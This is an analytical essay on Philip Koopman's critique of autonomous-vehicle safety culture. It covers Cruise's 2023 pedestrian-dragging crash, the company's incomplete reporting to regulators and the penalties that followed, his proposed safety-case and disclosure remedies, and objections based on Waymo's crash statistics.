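Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It did not find that the evidence established intent to mislead them. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the afternoon after the crash, which a company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to do. But some evidence does suggest intent. After the DMV meeting, a Cruise lawyer wrote to a colleague that no regulator had "really clued in" that the car had moved after running the woman over, and nobody corrected the misunderstanding.

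Koopman agrees that culture was part of the problem, and he doesn't accuse Cruise of deliberate deceit. He writes that a cover-up makes things worse whether it is "explicit or inadvertent". But the lawyers treated the affair as a failure to deal properly with regulators, while he thinks the vehicle, remote operation and crisis response all needed fundamental change.

Koopman acknowledges the weaknesses of his source, the Quinn Emanuel report. The lawyers interviewed no regulators and few contractors, and the attached technical report is heavily redacted. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, he advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favorably as possible. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that GM was also Quinn Emanuel's client and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

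That kind of bias makes the damaging parts of the report more believable. The report's gaps are a bigger problem for Koopman, because the lawyers did not review Cruise's safety processes. He admits he does not know whether Cruise had identified the risk of such a crash and accepted it, or had never considered it. So he has good evidence of how the company behaved in the day after the crash, but much less of how it handled hazards in the years before.

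### The penalties and the end of the robotaxi business

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Koopman suggests that the agency was reacting more to feeling duped than to the crash. But the first of the two grounds for the suspension was that Cruise's cars might "lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" when a pedestrian was involved. More candor from Cruise might have softened the order but would not have removed that concern. Cruise then halted driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles. The chief executive resigned, the company cut 24 percent of its workforce, and the injured woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

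The federal penalties came after Quinn Emanuel had finished its investigation. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). In November, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California charged the company with giving NHTSA a false record to impede or influence its investigation. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise admitted this and agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. According to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*, officials gave Cruise credit for investigating itself promptly and offering to cooperate. Cruise has now conceded more than its own lawyers found and more than Koopman alleged, though a company may admit to a charge to avoid a trial, and the admission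 does not settle which employees intended what.

Koopman argued in 2024 that secrecy hurt Cruise far more than the crash did. When GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work that December, it instead cited growing competition and the time and money needed to build the business, although the long suspension probably made it harder for Cruise to compete.

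## What remedies does Koopman propose, and how strong are the objections?

Koopman's remedies are meant to reveal a company's safety problems before a crash does. He wants the company to write down why it thinks its vehicles are safe, have outsiders check the reasoning, keep comparing it with what happens on the road, and publish the results. He doesn't expect these steps to replace safety culture. In a talk at MIT, *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman (2023) relies on culture to assure "fair dealing" when a company decides whether to deploy.

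### How the remedies would work

Koopman's remedies start with a safety case, which UL 4600 defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). A safety case would have required Toyota to produce evidence that the throttle's failsafe worked. At Cruise, a complete safety case would have shown whether the company had foreseen a crash like the one in October 2023 and accepted the risk.

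UL 4600 also covers a vehicle's total risk, whereas carmakers usually look at one hazard at a time. If a vehicle has 1,000 hazards and each kills somebody once in 10 billion miles, each hazard looks negligible alone. Together they would kill somebody once in 10 million miles, roughly ten times the rate for human drivers.

Koopman's next remedy is independent assessment, in which people who did not do the safety work, and do not answer to those who did, check whether the evidence supports the safety argument. When Uber cut its test crews from two people to one, an assessor could have asked who would now notice if the safety driver was looking at a phone.

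Safety performance indicators test, after launch, whether the assumptions in the safety case hold in real traffic. If a company assumes that its software loses track of a nearby pedestrian no more than once in a million miles, but finds in its logs that this happens every 50,000 miles, the safety case's argument has failed, even though nobody has been hurt. Uber could have tracked a very simple indicator, the share of time its safety drivers spent looking away from the road, because it already had a camera pointing at them.

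Koopman calls deployment governance (who decides to deploy and on what evidence) the number one ethical issue in the field. He would give outsiders a say in both the criteria and the decision. San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 robotaxi incidents by the time Koopman and Widen wrote. Eleven were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district that uses emergency services heavily. State law kept the city from restricting the cars.

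In a 2026 essay, *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman proposes including such concerns by treating each group's safety needs as a minimum that a vehicle has to meet. These minimums include doing no worse than human drivers on average, obeying the rules of the road, and not shifting risk onto an identifiable group. A company can't make up for failing one by excelling at another. Koopman imagines a country where robotaxis have cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding robotaxi that ran a red light. He is surely right that the public would not accept this.

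The example is too extreme to help with less clear-cut cases. A fleet might halve total deaths while making cycling 5 percent more dangerous. If cyclists could veto that fleet, many other people would die who could have lived. Koopman might allow such a fleet, since he rules out only a "substantive" increase in risk, but he doesn't say how large an increase is substantive.

The last remedy is disclosure. In *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, Yoshida and Koopman want companies to explain why each incident happened, say what they are doing about it, and show on a public dashboard whether the fix is working. That would have made Cruise's evasions harder. But Cruise left the dragging out of a legally required report, so disclosure rules work only if someone can check what companies disclose.

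### What he has asked of lawmakers

In July 2023 Koopman asked Congress to make companies follow safety standards that their own industry wrote. He listed UL 4600, ISO 26262 and three others, which cover cybersecurity, road testing and driving hazards that arise without a malfunction. He also said a safety management system was important. The Department of Transportation had proposed a similar framework in December 2020, but the proposal had stalled.

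He wanted companies to report the miles and hours their systems drive, every traffic violation, and any safety stop that blocks a lane for more than a minute. Regulators could then calculate rates and see much of the trouble that crash counts leave out.

Koopman also asked for a legal duty of care, under which a computer driver would owe other people the same care as a human driver and the manufacturer would be responsible for any breach. At present, someone hit by a robotaxi that ran a red light may have to prove that the product was defective, which is slow and expensive. With a duty of care, the victim could sue for negligence, as if a human had been driving. He opposed forced arbitration because it keeps safety problems out of public view.

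Koopman accepted a federal role in regulating the equipment but wanted states to keep control of driving behavior and cities to keep some power over local hazards. A city could, for example, keep robotaxis at least two blocks from a fire. He rejected the complaint that rules stifle innovation, citing a Mercedes-Benz car that lets its driver look away from the road. He said the company launched it first in Europe because a European regulation set out the requirements in advance.

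He has seen little progress since. Yoshida and Koopman wrote in 2026 that companies can still "deploy and scale up in secrecy" and answer for their safety only after dramatic incidents. Koopman still expects the car industry to accept its own standards eventually. He has also warned that proposed laws could label the automated driving system the "driver", which he worries would leave nobody accountable. In the fall of 2026 he criticized industry standards that are written behind closed doors and are influencing federal rules. This criticism is somewhat at odds with his request that Congress rely on standards the industry wrote for itself.

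### Do good results make culture irrelevant?

Safety culture may seem unimportant if robotaxis already crash less than human drivers. Most of the evidence on their crash rates comes from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares its crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same cities.

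| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% fewer |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

The first two rows of counts follow from Waymo's published rates and differences.

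The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers'.

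Slotkin (2026), a neurosurgeon, argues from figures like these in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that delay leads to more deaths. He thinks people judge robotaxis against an idealized version of their own driving. His example is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped at dark intersections because they sent confirmation requests to remote staff faster than the staff could answer. The stalled cars made the news although nobody was hurt, while the roughly 115 American crash deaths on an average day get far less attention. John Stossel says more bluntly in *Reason* that politicians who slow the technology have "blood on their hands".

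Koopman sees the blackout differently. In 2024, after an overloaded phone network stranded a group of robotaxis, he and Widen asked what would happen if a disaster cut the power to traffic signals. Waymo was lucky that the blackout didn't coincide with an earthquake or a large fire, when stalled cars could have blocked ambulances.

In September 2026 he set out several reasons to distrust safety claims based on crash statistics. They vary a good deal in strength.

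Each software update makes the earlier miles a weaker guide to current safety, but Waymo's record has held up through a long period of development. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* reports the company's earlier figure of 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles. Waymo has driven more than half of its current total since then, and its advantage has not shrunk, though a future update could still make the cars less safe.

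**Human baselines.** The human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, and Koopman considers data from the pandemic years especially unreliable. A sober driver in a new car would be a tougher comparison. But even if such drivers had serious-injury crashes at half the benchmark rate, the expected number would be 29, compared with Waymo's 3. The margin is thinner for injury crashes of all kinds, where drivers with a fifth of the benchmark rate would come close to matching Waymo.

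**Empty cars.** An empty robotaxi has no occupants to injure, so a fleet that often drives empty will have fewer injury crashes however well it drives. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. This probably makes the overall injury figure look better than the driving warrants, but it can't explain the fall in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists.

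Koopman's 2023 slides give an urban death rate of 0.86 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about 2.3 deaths over Waymo's total distance, with roughly a one in ten chance of causing none. So even a record of no deaths would not quite prove that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers would. Koopman told Congress in 2023 that about 100 million miles without a death might be enough. That threshold was too generous to the industry.

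**Risk to other road users.** Robotaxis that brake for no reason or stop in a traffic lane can cause trouble for others. Waymo leaves crashes in which nothing touched its car out of its comparison with human drivers, because police data count human crashes in the same way. If a robotaxi brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash won't appear in the comparison. Waymo's advantage is also smallest in rear-end crashes, which make up about half of its injury crashes. This fits Koopman's concern, but the published totals don't show which car hit which, or whether the robotaxi had braked without cause. In Austin, according to James, a quarter of the robotaxi incidents reported over three years involved blocked traffic or ignored police directions.

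Together, these objections don't overturn the finding that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile in the places where they drive. Koopman has called Waymo's claims "overstated", which is fair for claims about deaths or about every city. His point that the claims don't apply to other companies is better supported, because Waymo's competitors don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't work out how often their cars crash. The president of IIHS accepts that Waymo's cars are safer "on a limited scale", but he also says the current data system is inadequate for monitoring a large expansion, and so agrees with Koopman that better reporting is needed.

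Koopman has also lowered the safety standard he proposes. According to a student's notes on the 2023 MIT talk, he said that autonomous vehicles needed to be 100 times better than human drivers, with a factor of ten for uncertainty and another factor of ten for the way the technology redistributes risk. In the 2026 essay, he asks that they do no worse than human drivers on average while meeting his other minimums. Waymo is about 20 times better than its benchmark on serious injuries, so on that measure it would fall short of the earlier standard but meet the newer requirement for average performance.

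In 2023, Koopman answered the objection about delay by arguing that other road users never agreed to take part in testing, so a company may not put them at greater risk in order to deploy sooner. That is a weak reply to Slotkin, who thinks the cars reduce the risk. A better reply is that the safety benefit so far is small. Waymo's whole record amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, whereas US road crashes injured 2.74 million people in 2019. Yoshida and Koopman think robotaxis are decades away from making a difference to public health. If so, delaying deployment by a few months for an assessment would lead to few additional injuries now, though a rule that slowed growth for years could lead to many.

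Good results also don't show that culture is unimportant, because a good culture may have helped produce them. Waymo, the company with the best-documented record, already does two of the things Koopman recommends, at least in form. It says it uses a safety case to judge whether its software is ready, and it publishes its mileage voluntarily.

### Can anyone measure culture before a crash?

Koopman's main examples of bad culture all come from companies that had disasters. After a disaster, investigators read the emails and find warnings that managers ignored. A company with equally bad habits and better luck doesn't get this scrutiny, so it is hard to know how well the warning signs predict disasters.

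*Maintaining a Healthy Safety Culture in Autonomous Vehicle Development and Operations*, a 2026 paper by Michael Wagner (Koopman's co-author on deployment) and Michele Gittleman, offers a partial answer. They propose linking the clauses of UL 4600 to a company's processes and attaching indicators to them, such as how often the automation disengages or how accurately it perceives its surroundings. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the company would investigate without looking for someone to punish. Their "just culture" would still hold people accountable, because it distinguishes between acceptable human error, at-risk behavior and recklessness.

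The abstract presents this as a proposal and mentions no data from any company. The indicators it lists also measure the vehicle more than the organization. A high disengagement rate may result from bad software or a cautious safety driver. To learn about culture, a company would have to record how people responded to the indicators, for instance how long a warning went unread or how often managers raised a threshold instead of fixing the fault. These measurements would fit Koopman's definition of safety culture well, though managers could still game them once bonuses depended on them.

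Koopman has not offered a scale for measuring culture. The closest he comes to a test that outsiders can use is whether a company's fixes work. Yoshida and Koopman ask why a promised fix did not prevent "the next dozen similar incidents", and they mention robotaxis that keep passing stopped school buses and driving into floodwater. Outsiders can apply this test before anyone dies. But a fix may fail because the problem is hard, even in a company where everyone reports honestly and managers listen.

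This may be why he has been more careful about today's companies than about Cruise. Before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Koopman wrote in *Tesla robotaxi deployment in Austin* (2025) that "nobody outside Tesla can know" whether the cars would be safe. He noted that Tesla had chosen a launch date before its answers to federal regulators were due, and said that the real launch would come when it removed the safety driver. He criticizes Waymo mostly for how its cars behave and how it presents its statistics. He doesn't claim to know whether Waymo listens to engineers who bring bad news, and no outsider has published the kind of internal record that exists for Cruise.

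### Paperwork and paid assessors

A company can also produce all the right documents and change nothing. UL 4600 is vulnerable to this because it defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk according to the safety case, which the company writes. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that this leaves the company to decide what "safe" means. It could set a low bar and then show at great length that it had met it. Koopman seems aware of the danger, since one of his 2023 slides on what people mean by "safe" lists conformance to standards and safety cases alongside "Safety is our #1 priority".

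Koopman's remedies include several protections. UL 4600 has long lists of prompts, which make it harder to overlook an awkward hazard by accident. If outside groups help set the minimums, the company can't choose them alone. Safety performance indicators are probably the best protection, because a company that counts its near misses honestly can't explain them away in a document.

Much then depends on the assessor, whom the company usually pays. Payment alone need not ruin an assessment, since Cruise's law firm reported facts that embarrassed its client. But the firm did not review Cruise's safety processes, which suggests that companies should not be able to narrow an assessment's scope. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, so assessors' careers should not depend on the managers whose work they check. Assessors also need full access to what they are assessing,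 and Koopman did not get full access to Toyota's code.

Even then, a company can shop for a lenient assessor, and carmakers have a reason to do so because they fear a bad assessment will end up in court. A regulator could choose the assessor or require publication of the findings. Koopman settled neither point in his testimony to Congress. He said independent assessment was essential, but the rule he asked for would have let manufacturers certify themselves. Federal regulators would then have had to catch any false certificates, and he said at the same hearing that they needed far more software expertise than they had.
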